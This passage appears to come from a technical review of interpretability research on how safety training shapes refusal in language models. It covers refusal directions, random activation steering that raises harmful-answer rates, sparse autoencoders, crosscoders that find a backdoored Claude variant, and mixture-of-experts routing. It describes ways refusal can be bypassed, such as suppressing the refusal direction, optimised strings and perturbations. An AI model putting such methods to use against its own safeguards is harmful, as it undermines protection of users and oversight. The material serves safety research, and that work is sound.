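Here $f(x)$ is the activation, $\mu_c$ is the centre of the safe or unsafe class, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training activations around the class centres. The formula measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. A shift of 2 counts as 20 typical deviations in a direction where activations typically vary by 0.1, but only half of one where they vary by 4. The measure can therefore detect an unusual move along a direction that the safety data hardly covers, even when the ordinary distance is small.

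The filter then takes the smaller of the two distances:

$$d_{\min}(x)=\min\big(d_{\text{safe}}(x),\,d_{\text{unsafe}}(x)\big)$$

If the smaller of the two distances is above a threshold, the filter treats the input as unfamiliar. A jailbreak that looks safe would have a small $d_{\text{safe}}$, while one unlike anything in the training data would have two large distances. In the example on the line, with a spread of 1, the smaller distance is 0 for the typical safe input and 50 for the distant one.

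For a real chat model, the reference activations should come from its own safety data, but developers seldom publish that data. Liu and colleagues instead used 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions from other sources. An input far from those instructions might still be close to something in the model's training data.

The artificial models avoid this problem and also allow a control in which harmless inputs contain the same held-out tokens as harmful ones. If both kinds of input land together, far from the two trained clusters, the harmful ones probably succeed because they are unfamiliar. If the harmful ones land among familiar safe inputs, the model is treating them as safe. The comparison would have to use the same layer and token position throughout and include both failed and successful attacks.

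A probe that separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts would not show whether the safety update acts on the jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that the two kinds of prompt become reliably separable in early layers, but its jailbreaks mostly used role-play, explicit instructions to ignore safety rules and similar devices. A probe could separate the prompts by that style alone, even if the safety update did not act on it at all. In the artificial models, the size of $\Delta Wa$ is more direct evidence because it measures how strongly the update acts on each input, wherever that input lies.

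## Refusal directions and disturbances away from them

If a model refuses whenever its activation has a large enough component along one direction, safety training reaches only the inputs that produce this component. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found good evidence for such a direction in open chat models. Later studies have found more directions, and some have perturbed activations to test whether the model still refuses.

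### How researchers find the direction

The usual method is difference in means. Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens just after the instruction. At each layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

$$r_i^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}h_i^{(\ell)}(t)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}h_i^{(\ell)}(t)$$

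$H$ and $S$ are the sets of harmful and harmless instructions, and $h$ is the activation. Subtracting the average activation over $S$ from the average over $H$ cancels whatever the two sets share. For example, if the averages are (5, 2) for $H$ and (1, 2) for $S$, the difference is (4, 0), which points along the first axis. But any systematic difference besides harmfulness, such as topic or tone, also ends up in the vector.

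This produced one candidate for every layer and position. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on 32 more instructions of each kind with little effect on other behaviour. They repeated this for 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the chosen vector to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers suppressed the direction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. The researchers call this an existence proof and note that the direction might represent something like harm or danger rather than refusal itself.

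Most of these tests used plainly worded requests, where safety training already works. An unusual request may not activate the refusal direction at all. In a test of one machine-optimised string on one model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, adding the string to harmful requests reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. Random strings of the same length left the similarity high. The direction may still have been able to cause refusal, but requests with the optimised string no longer activated it.

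### What safety training changes

Arditi and colleagues also took the refusal direction from four chat models and compared it with activations in the pretrained versions. Harmful instructions already produced activations much more similar to this direction than harmless ones did. They conclude that safety training mostly connects refusal to a representation formed during pretraining. If so, this would help safety training apply to inputs outside its own data, but not to those that don't activate the representation.

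*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) seems to disagree, reporting that training after pretraining changes the refusal direction and that the pretrained model's direction has only a limited effect on the trained model. Both results can be true. Suppose the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the harmful and harmless averages in the pretrained model are one unit apart. Along the trained model's direction, those averages are half a unit apart, which is enough to separate them if individual prompts vary by only 0.1. But a unit step along the pretrained model's direction moves the trained model's activations only half a unit along the trained model's direction, which may be too little to make it refuse.

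The training objective also affects the refusal direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three pretrained models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each safety decision, and ORPO, a preference method related to DPO. Each version's direction diverged from the pretrained model's and from the other versions'. The directions from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction from fine-tuning with reasoning.

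They then tested the models on 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded and the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreaks | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless refused | Gemma 2 9B, jailbreaks | Gemma 2 9B, harmless refused | Qwen3 8B, jailbreaks | Qwen3 8B, harmless refused |
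|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretraining only | 56 | 6 | 59 | 0 | 51 | 17 |
| Supervised | 48 | 60 | 44 | 36 | 35 | 62 |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45 | 43 | 39 | 1 | 37 | 24 |
| ORPO | 22 | 34 | 3 | 32 | 19 | 32 |

Models with similar refusal directions still differed widely in how well they resisted jailbreaks. In Gemma's later layers, the directions from supervised training and ORPO had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.8, but jailbreaks succeeded 44 per cent of the time after one method and 3 per cent after the other. A refusal direction describes how the average harmful request differs from the average harmless one, but doesn't measure how far a disguised request moves along it.

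Supervised training also increased refusals of harmless prompts that looked harmful much more than refusals of disguised harmful prompts. In Llama, it raised refusals of harmless prompts by 54 points and lowered successful jailbreaks by only 8.

Some of ORPO's advantage could come from its training data. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences to the objective and treat the data as fixed, but ORPO needs pairs of responses, so they trained it on a different dataset of 11,179 prompts. The supervised runs used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts.

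### Secondary directions

Difference in means returns a single vector by construction, so it can hide several smaller effects. Pan and colleagues instead compared activations before and after training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, then found the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ that best predict the new activations from the old ones:

$$\min_{W,b}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h_{\text{after}}-(W h_{\text{before}}+b)\big\|^2$$

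If training changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$ and $b$ would be zero. The researchers therefore ranked the directions of $W-I$ by their singular values, which measure how strongly each contributes to the shift. The "effective rank" is the number of directions needed to account for a chosen share of the sum of the squared singular values. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, their squares are 9, 1 and 1, so the first direction accounts for 82 per cent of the sum. The effective rank is then 1 at a threshold of 80 per cent and 3 at a threshold of 95 per cent.

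After supervised training, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 in the last layer. After DPO, it kept rising through the last layer. The dominant direction predicted refusals well in the later layers. A smaller direction in layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and worked against the dominant direction in layer 25. Another smaller direction responded when a prompt combined an imaginary scene with a demand for a cheerful opening. Without that direction, the model could no longer refuse one family of jailbreaks but could still refuse the others.

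The model had therefore learned, in part, to recognise the jailbreaks in its training data. Pan and colleagues tested this with harmful prompts reworded to avoid the phrases that had triggered refusal. After the model had trained on 160 examples of each type, the four ordinary types of jailbreak succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time, but the reworded prompts still succeeded 30 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that secondary directions can tie refusal to familiar wording. However, the starting model was already safety-trained, so the experiment shows only the effect of additional training against jailbreaks. The first round of safety training may have worked differently.

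### How many directions control refusal

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction can control refusal, which does not rule out others. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues later found cones of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are enough to control refusal. They count a behaviour as $t$-dimensional if control over it improves as they add directions up to $t$ and then levels off. The directions must both produce the behaviour where it is normally absent and suppress it where it is normally present, while keeping the text coherent. They tested sets of 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

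In both models, one direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and more directions added little. In Qwen, several different directions worked about equally well. But even five directions did not reliably control what Wang and colleagues call refusal in general contexts, such as declining to explain nuclear fusion because an instruction says to refuse everything.

This could mean that safety training creates an unusually simple kind of refusal, but Wang and colleagues also built the two sets of directions differently. For safety refusals, they compared harmful with harmless *prompts*. For general refusals, they compared refusing with agreeing *responses* to the same harmless prompt. Responses vary in more ways than the presence or absence of harm, so the method may explain part of the gap. Training history may also contribute. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of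 Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) notes that models usually learn to refuse unsafe questions and questions they can't answer in different stages and from different data. In its experiments, models learn both kinds of refusal under one protocol to remove this difference.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. But steering along any of them (adding the direction to the model's activations as it runs) produced much the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. Later layers may turn many different signals into the same response. If so, the model could refuse an unfamiliar harmful request even if the request's activations have only a small component along the usual refusal direction. A small component alone would then be weak evidence that safety training had missed the request.

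### What random vectors do

In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues measured what happens to refusals when activations move in an arbitrary direction. They added a random vector to the activations at one layer:

$$h'=h+c\,\mu\,v$$

Here $v$ is a random vector of length 1, $\mu$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, and $c$ sets the strength, so at $c=0.75$ the added vector is three quarters as long as a typical activation. The researchers added it at every token of the prompt and the response except special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a turn.

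Without the disturbance, the models gave harmful answers to none of the test requests. In the paper's main result, the disturbance raised the rate to between 1 and 13 per cent, depending on the model and the prompt. The range in the paper's first version was 2 to 27 per cent. Such a large revision is a reason to treat the exact figures as rough, but the rate rises from zero in both versions.

The main test used 1,000 random vectors per model and 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection. The researchers applied the vectors at the middle layer and chose strengths that left general ability mostly intact.

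| Model | Strength $c$ | Harmful answers over all requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 3.8% |

They also ran Falcon3 7B at a strength of 0.5. The rates varied widely by subject. For Llama, they ranged from 0.1 per cent for sexual content and economic harm to 13 per cent for fraud and deception.

A separate test repeated a single request while varying the strength from 0.25 to 2. Falcon's rate peaked at 3 per cent at a strength of 0.75, then fell as its text became incoherent. Llama's rate reached 18 per cent at a strength of 2, above the paper's headline range. Llama was most vulnerable at layer 16, halfway through the model, and much less vulnerable in the late layers.

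Qwen3 8B, in reasoning mode, judged whether each response was harmful. Its instructions were to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe and to ignore disclaimers. People checked 100 of the Llama responses it marked as harmful and agreed that 94 were harmful, so false alarms account for at most a small part of the effect. They did not check the responses it marked as safe, so the true rate of harmful responses could be higher.

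Many of the vectors drew harmful answers. In Llama, 387 of the 1,000 did so on at least five requests. But a vector that worked on one category of harm was rarely much more effective than average on another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each successful vector simply switches refusal off.

### An untrained region or a broken computation

These results have two plausible explanations. The disturbance may move the activation into a region where safety training never taught the model to refuse, or it may damage a learned refusal computation that would otherwise apply.

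In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, a disturbance of 0.75 is 48 times an activation's typical component along a random direction. Ordinary text is very unlikely to produce activations like these, so pretraining probably didn't cover them any more than safety training did. Yet Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than 1 per cent at this strength, so much of what the model had learned evidently still worked. Being far from the training data is therefore not enough to explain the harmful answers.

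A random vector could damage refusal even if it has no component along the refusal direction. Before most later steps, the model rescales the activation to a standard length. Adding a vector $c$ times as long as the activation, at right angles to it, increases the activation's length by a factor of $\sqrt{1+c^2}$, so rescaling shrinks all the original components by the same factor. At $c=0.75$ they fall to 80 per cent of their usual size, and at $c=2$ to 45 per cent. Suppose a request produces a refusal score of 2.4 and the model refuses at 2 or above. At 80 per cent, the score is 1.92 and the model complies. The model would still refuse a request that originally scored 4. This is a simplification, because later layers add new signals, but it would explain why most refusals survive and why some subjects are much more vulnerable than others.

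Studies of vectors with a known purpose also support the second reading. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness. In five of the six, the more a vector pointed against the refusal direction, the more it increased the success of a simple jailbreak, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, did not show this relationship. In the other five, the vectors seem to have interfered directly with a refusal signal that the model would otherwise have used.

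Random vectors have little overlap with any given direction, so overlap with the refusal direction can't be the main reason they produce harmful answers. Korznikov and colleagues also tested 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features, which produced harmful answers about as often as random vectors did. The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine of only 0.027 with the refusal direction. They conclude that the vectors interfere with refusal in a more complicated, nonlinear way.

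Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that even steering vectors built for a specific purpose do much of their damage outside the refusal direction. Steering raised the average jailbreak success rate on Qwen2.5 14B from 9 to 27 per cent. Removing the refusal direction from the steering vectors lowered the rate to 19 per cent, while removing a direction learned for each vector lowered it to 7.5 per cent. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the rate from 1.5 to 12.5 per cent, and the two corrections lowered it to 10.8 and 2.3 per cent respectively. The learned direction had an advantage because Li and Kasneci optimised it to restore refusals, but the gap is too large to dismiss. A vector can evidently weaken refusals while barely changing the model's activations along the best-known refusal direction.

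Damage to the refusal computation seems the more likely explanation for most of the harmful answers, but none of these studies rules out the other explanation. Tests with random vectors are also weak evidence about unusual prompts, because a request in a rare language changes the activation in ways that depend on its meaning and probably never shifts every token's activation by the same large random vector.

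### A before-and-after test

Korznikov and colleagues included useful controls: undisturbed runs, a range of strengths and layers, a check on general ability, and a judge that did not count nonsense as compliance. But they tested only finished chat models, so their results can't show what safety training changed in the disturbed states.

The published figures do not show how well safety training reaches these disturbed states, because they lack a comparison with an earlier copy of the same model that has learned to follow instructions but has had no safety training. Klerings and colleagues used such a copy to study grammatical forms. Researchers could disturb both copies with the same vectors, scaled to each copy's own activations. Suppose the safety-trained model gives harmful answers 5 per cent of the time when disturbed. If the earlier copy does so 60 per cent of the time, safety training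 has removed over nine tenths of the harmful answers in those states and reaches them well. If the earlier copy's rate is also 5 per cent, perhaps because its text often breaks down, safety training has made no measurable difference there.

The test should include harmless requests too. If the disturbance makes the finished model answer more harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones, it has probably blurred the distinction between them. If it only reduces refusals, it has probably weakened the refusal signal. Counting refusals and incoherent responses separately would also help, since the judge in *The Rogue Scalpel* counts both as safe.

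Behaviour alone may still not distinguish an untrained region from a broken computation. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare the two copies' activations and next-token predictions on the same disturbed inputs. If the difference between the copies nearly disappears, safety training has little effect in that region. If the difference remains and still favours refusal but is too small to change the answer, the training has weak reach but not strong reach. If the activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but the predictions no longer favour refusal, the fault is probably in the later steps.

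Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, found that training on disturbed activations made models' safety more robust. This does not settle whether safety fine-tuning reaches rarely activated regions either, because the added training could teach a model to refuse in states it had never learned to handle or could equally strengthen a refusal computation that was already there.

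## Features that rarely fire

A refusal direction is a difference between average activations over a hundred or so prompts, so it gives little information about a concept absent from those prompts. To study individual concepts, researchers break activations into sparse features and compare those features before and after training, but this method works best on common features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

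A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $h$ and gives each feature $i$ a strength $f_i(h)$, which is zero or positive. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, $\hat h=b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$, where $b$ is a constant vector. Training minimises the average of

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(h)$$

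The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss for every unit of feature strength and so keeps most features at zero. The intuition, from Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, is that a single text contains only a few of the huge number of concepts a whole dataset may span.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder record features as weaker than they are. If an activation consists of one feature direction of length 1 with true strength $a$, recording it at strength $f$ gives a loss of $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is lowest at $f=a-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=1$, the autoencoder records a true strength of 3 as 2.5 and a true strength of 0.4 as 0. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest few features.

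### How often the safety data triggers a rare feature

If a feature fires on each token with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that it never fires in $n$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of never firing in a safety dataset of 1 million tokens. In 30 million tokens it should fire three times on average, and the chance that it never fires falls to 5 per cent.

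Real features tend to fire in bursts, which makes it more likely that a feature never fires in a given sample of text. If a feature is expected to fire three times in 30 million tokens, but fires ten times in each document that mentions its topic, the expected number of such documents is only 0.3. The chance that the feature never fires in those 30 million tokens is then 74 per cent.

The relevant firing rate is the one in the safety data, not the one on the web. A feature for nerve agents could be very rare in ordinary text but quite common among harmful requests, while a feature for an obscure dialect is probably rare in both. Even the rate in the safety data measures only the direct training signal. Training can change a feature that never fired, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt and activations overlap between prompts, and three firings may be too few to teach the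 model anything.

A feature that rarely fires is hard to tell from a broken one. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) counts a feature as "dead" if it fires on fewer than one in 10 million tokens, and measured this on about 10 million tokens. A working feature that fires at exactly that rate would have a more than one in three chance of never firing in the sample. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, used a sample of 100,000 tokens. It treated about 10 per cent silent features as satisfactory and noted that these include both ultra-rare features and training failures.

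### Small changes in activations, larger changes in features

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model, on different tasks, using 2,000 examples for each of the three below. The safety examples taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Chopra ran 100 held-out examples of each task through the model before and after training, and passed both sets of activations through an autoencoder trained on the original model. The table shows the cosine similarity between before and after, where 1 means no change in direction.

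| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Sparse features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Sparse features, layer 22 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

After safety training, the activations at layer 22 still had a cosine similarity of 0.980 to the originals, while the similarity of their sparse features had dropped to 0.707. These numbers are compatible because, at a cosine of 0.980, the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is a fifth of the new activation's length. The autoencoders also set a feature to zero when it falls below a threshold, so with a threshold of 1, a drop from 1.05 to 0.95 removes the feature completely. Some of the lost similarity may also come from using an autoencoder trained on the original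 model, which fits the new one less well.

Chopra also looked for features that switched on or off. Chopra identified the main directions in which training had moved the activations, shifted the original activations along each one, and flagged the directions that flipped unusually many features. For safety training, this produced 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. Safety was the only one of four tasks with more flipped features in the earlier layer, and Chopra concludes that safety training acts unusually early in the network.

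I would be wary of this conclusion.

The analysis lists ten features for every flagged direction, so the counts of 30 and 10 mean only that it flagged three directions in the earlier layer and one in the late layer. Measured by similarity scores, the features changed more in the late layer, despite its lower count.

Only 2 of the 40 flipped features related to safety. The rest concerned reasoning, formatting, code and other topics, which is further evidence that training only weakly affects features outside its subject. But the study does not test rare features. Its test prompts came from the same task as its training prompts, and it counted flips on 500 tokens, where a feature that fires once in 10 million would almost certainly not fire.

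### Features that only look new

An autoencoder trained on the original model has no entry for a feature that training created. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a single strength $f_i$ but two directions, one for each model. The loss, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues give it in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, is the average of

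$$\sum_m\|h^m-\hat h^m\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_m\|d_i^m\|$$

where $m$ runs over the two models. If a feature's direction has a length near zero in the pretrained model and a substantial length in the trained one, the feature appears to be new.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many features that seem new are not. It identified two faults, both caused by the sparsity penalty.

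The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the pretrained one. With $\lambda=1$, by the same arithmetic as before, the crosscoder records 2.5 and 0, so a concept that training only strengthened looks like one that training created.

The second fault splits a shared concept into two features, one for each model. The penalty cannot prevent this, because it costs the same either way:

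$$f\,(\|d^{\text{base}}\|+\|d^{\text{chat}}\|)=f\,(\|d^{\text{base}}\|+0)+f\,(0+\|d^{\text{chat}}\|)$$

To detect both faults, the researchers measured how much of each apparently new feature they needed to explain the pretrained model's activations, compared with the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. To correct the faults, they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text. This removes the pressure that shrinks weak directions. It also discourages splitting, because two features use up two places where one would do.

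| Models compared | Apparently new, with penalty | False | Apparently new, with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B, pretrained and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

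Several of the 134 features in Gemma concerned refusal. One fired on a question about building a bomb but not on a hostile remark about French people, another did the reverse, and a third fired on both. A fourth fired after the model had already refused. When the researchers added the first feature to a question about making cheese, the model began by declining on safety grounds. Refusal in this model therefore has several fairly specific triggers, and a harmful request that activates none of them could conceivably get an answer. However, the comparison covers all of Gemma's chat training, so it can't show which features came from the safety data. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different places.

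These 134 features are also not rare in any ordinary sense, since about 40 per cent of them fired mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which occur in every chat.

The crosscoder's dictionary also missed much of the difference between the pretrained model and the chat model. Minder and colleagues tried to turn the pretrained model's activations into the chat model's by adding what the crosscoder learned. This closed 78 per cent of the gap between the models' next-token predictions over the first nine tokens measured, but only 59 per cent over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it captured.

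### Why small and rare changes go missing

The zeros in the last two rows of the table are suspicious because a strict version of the ratio test still found 13 features specific to the medical model. Training had therefore changed something in that model that could not be seen from the lengths of the directions.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, attribute the problem to the training objective. A crosscoder can keep only a limited number of features active, and most of the reduction in its error comes from features that are common and shared. In an example from Minder and colleagues, the objective favors a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each of two models, or 1.2 in total, over a new feature that lowers it by 1.0 in only one. Rarity makes the disadvantage far worse. Leaving out a feature of strength 50 that fires once in 10 million tokens adds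 0.00025 to the average squared error, 400 times less than the roughly 0.1 added by leaving out a feature of strength 1 that fires on a tenth of tokens.

Delta-Crosscoder adds a second loss for the difference between the models. If $\Delta$ is the trained model's activation minus the original's, the new term is

$$\big\|\Delta-(W_{\text{trained}}-W_{\text{original}})\,z\big\|^2$$

where each $W$ holds one model's feature directions and $z$ holds the strengths of the features not reserved for shared concepts. Shared features therefore can't absorb the difference. The researchers also had both models answer the same general prompts and included those responses in the data, to bring out the effects of training.

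The method found a feature that strengthened or weakened the trained behaviour in all ten models tested, each of which had learned something narrow in fine-tuning, such as a false belief about baking or a secret word. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features found one in six of the ten. When the method was applied to two identical models, no feature stood out, which is good evidence that it doesn't find differences where there are none.

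This solves only part of the problem, because the new loss is still an average over text, and a large change that appears on one token in 10 million contributes almost nothing to it. The ten changes were small and specific, but most showed up readily in the data or in responses to general prompts, whereas a gap in safety training might not show up in either.

Rarely firing features are much easier to find when researchers know where to look. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a version of Claude trained to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a tag appeared in the prompt. They fine-tuned one dictionary on the changed model and on the tagged data, in both orders, and looked for features whose directions moved each time. The tagged data made up only 1 per cent of the mixture. Of 256,000 features, 169 moved substantially, and 12 per cent of those were related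 to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. The method also produced false positives. When they used the same data with a model that had never learned the behaviour, 17 per cent of the features in the same region looked relevant, but amplifying them did not produce the behaviour.

### Dictionaries are weakest on rare concepts

Researchers usually train these dictionaries on general text, which makes the dictionaries least reliable for features that rarely fire. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) recount in *Decoding Dark Matter* that one very large dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. Capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might require a dictionary of a billion features.

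According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the average gradient on an isolated feature's direction is proportional to the probability $\rho$ that the feature fires. The same error therefore produces an update a million times smaller for a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens than for one that fires once in 10. The paper proposes a training method that divides out this factor and tests it on artificial data with 16,384 known features, scoring the rarest quarter separately. Features in real language models can't be scored this way because the true features aren't known.

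A sparse autoencoder can score well overall and still learn rare features poorly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens achieved much of the performance of one trained on 500 million, but that separate training runs learned the same individual features much more consistently with more data. A feature that fires on one in 10 million tokens would fire an average of 0.5 times in the smaller sample and 50 times in the larger.

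Larger dictionaries pick up rarer features, but their features fire less reliably on average. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested features on text similar to the text that normally activates them, and found this drop in reliability even after controlling for how often the features fired. A feature that seems rare may therefore represent a more common concept that the dictionary often misses. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found a similar problem in image models when it matched features to labelled concepts. For the rare label of a bird with purple underparts, none of the four images retrieved through the matched feature showed one.

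Muhamed and colleagues offer a practical remedy, which is to specialise. They started with 9,200 tokens of physics text, used them to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a general web collection, and fine-tuned an existing autoencoder on the result. It then had features for a larger share of the rare words in physics papers than one fine-tuned on the whole collection. They found similar results for toxic text. In some versions they also changed the objective to

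$$\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,tL_i}\Big)$$

where $L_i$ is the usual loss on example $i$. A large $t$ gives the worst-reconstructed examples most of the weight. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 9, the ordinary average is 3, but with $t=1$ this formula gives about 7.6. It improved coverage of rare words further, at some cost in how finely the features separated concepts.

The remedy depends on the starting text, and someone has to suspect that a region matters before they can collect examples of it. It may therefore miss the most worrying gaps in safety training, which are those nobody has thought of. For concepts that researchers can already name, an autoencoder may not be the best tool. Peng and colleagues review large comparisons in which simple classifiers detected known concepts at least as well as autoencoders did, and argue that autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown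 concepts.

### Does safety training change rare features less?

No published study seems to have related how often a feature fires to how much safety training changed it. The closest results concern features that exist in only one of two compared models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these features fire about ten times as often as shared ones, and Minder and colleagues saw the same tendency in Gemma.

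Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that features exclusive to one model fire more often than shared ones because of the crosscoder's limited size, which is probably a better explanation than training mostly affecting common features. They built artificial data in which they controlled how often each feature fired. Shared and exclusive features fired equally often when the dictionary had 4,096 places for 450 true features, but exclusive ones fired more when it had 1,024 places for 700. When places are scarce, a feature that helps to reconstruct only one model apparently has to fire often to be included. Their comparison of real models also used a model trained only to be helpful, so it isn't evidence about safety training.

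A proper test would train two copies of an instruction-tuned model, one on safety data and the other on the same amount of harmless data. The second copy would show how much features change under any further training. Researchers would train a dictionary on activations from both copies, including extra text about rare concepts, and keep only the features that reappear when they train the dictionary again. They would then count how often each feature fires in the safety data itself.

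The main practical difficulty is collecting enough examples. Researchers would need about a billion tokens of random text to get 100 examples of a feature that fires once every 10 million tokens, so they would have to retrieve relevant passages instead. They should choose those passages by content. If they chose passages where the feature fired in the original model, many of the activations would be barely above the threshold, and almost any training would appear to weaken the feature.

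The measurement should also cover only the tokens where the feature is relevant. Suppose training changes two features by 5 units whenever they fire. One fires on one token in 10, and the other on one in 10 million. Averaged over all tokens, the changes are 0.5 and 0.0000005, so the rare feature would look untouched even though training changed both equally.

That would settle weak reach. To test strong reach, the researchers could pick a few hundred rare concepts, assign each at random to appear in 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 safety examples, and then test the model on harmful and harmless requests involving each one. If the model refused harmful requests about concepts with no examples as reliably as those with 1,000, and still answered the harmless ones, safety training would evidently reach features it had never activated. If refusals rose only with the number of examples, the exposure calculation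 would be a fair guide to where the gaps are. Kumar and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing scarce and common categories of harm, but even a category that makes up 1 per cent of the prompts is far from rare in the sense used here.

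## Rarely used experts in mixture-of-experts models

Experts are easier to study than sparse features because each is a separate block of weights and researchers can count exactly how often the router selects it.

### Routing and gradients

In a mixture-of-experts layer, each expert is a feed-forward network, and the router scores all of them for each token. Take a layer with eight experts that uses two per token, as in Mixtral-8x7B. Suppose the router gives expert 3 a score of 2, expert 6 a score of 1 and the others less. It drops the other six and converts the top two scores into weights that add up to one, here 0.73 and 0.27. For an incoming activation $x$, the layer then computes

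$$y=0.73\,E_3(x)+0.27\,E_6(x)$$

Expert 1 does not appear in this sum, so a small change to its weights cannot change $y$. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, state the general rule. If $R$ is the set of selected experts and $\theta_e$ are the weights of expert $e$, then

$$e\notin R\;\Rightarrow\;\frac{\partial y}{\partial\theta_e}=0$$

When an expert is not selected for a token, the gradient from that token through the expert's own output is exactly zero, and the unselected experts can be identified from routing logs. In a dense layer, by contrast, every token uses the same weights, so an update for one prompt nearly always has some effect on others. Experts are therefore an unusually clean test of whether safety training reaches parts of a model that its data seldom uses.

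An expert that receives no gradient can still behave differently after training, because training also changes the attention layers and earlier experts that produce its input. Many recent models also have shared experts, which process every token. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, looked for safety-related neurons in four such models and found them in the shared experts at 63 to 89 per cent of their density in the routed experts, so some of the computation behind refusals does not depend on the router.

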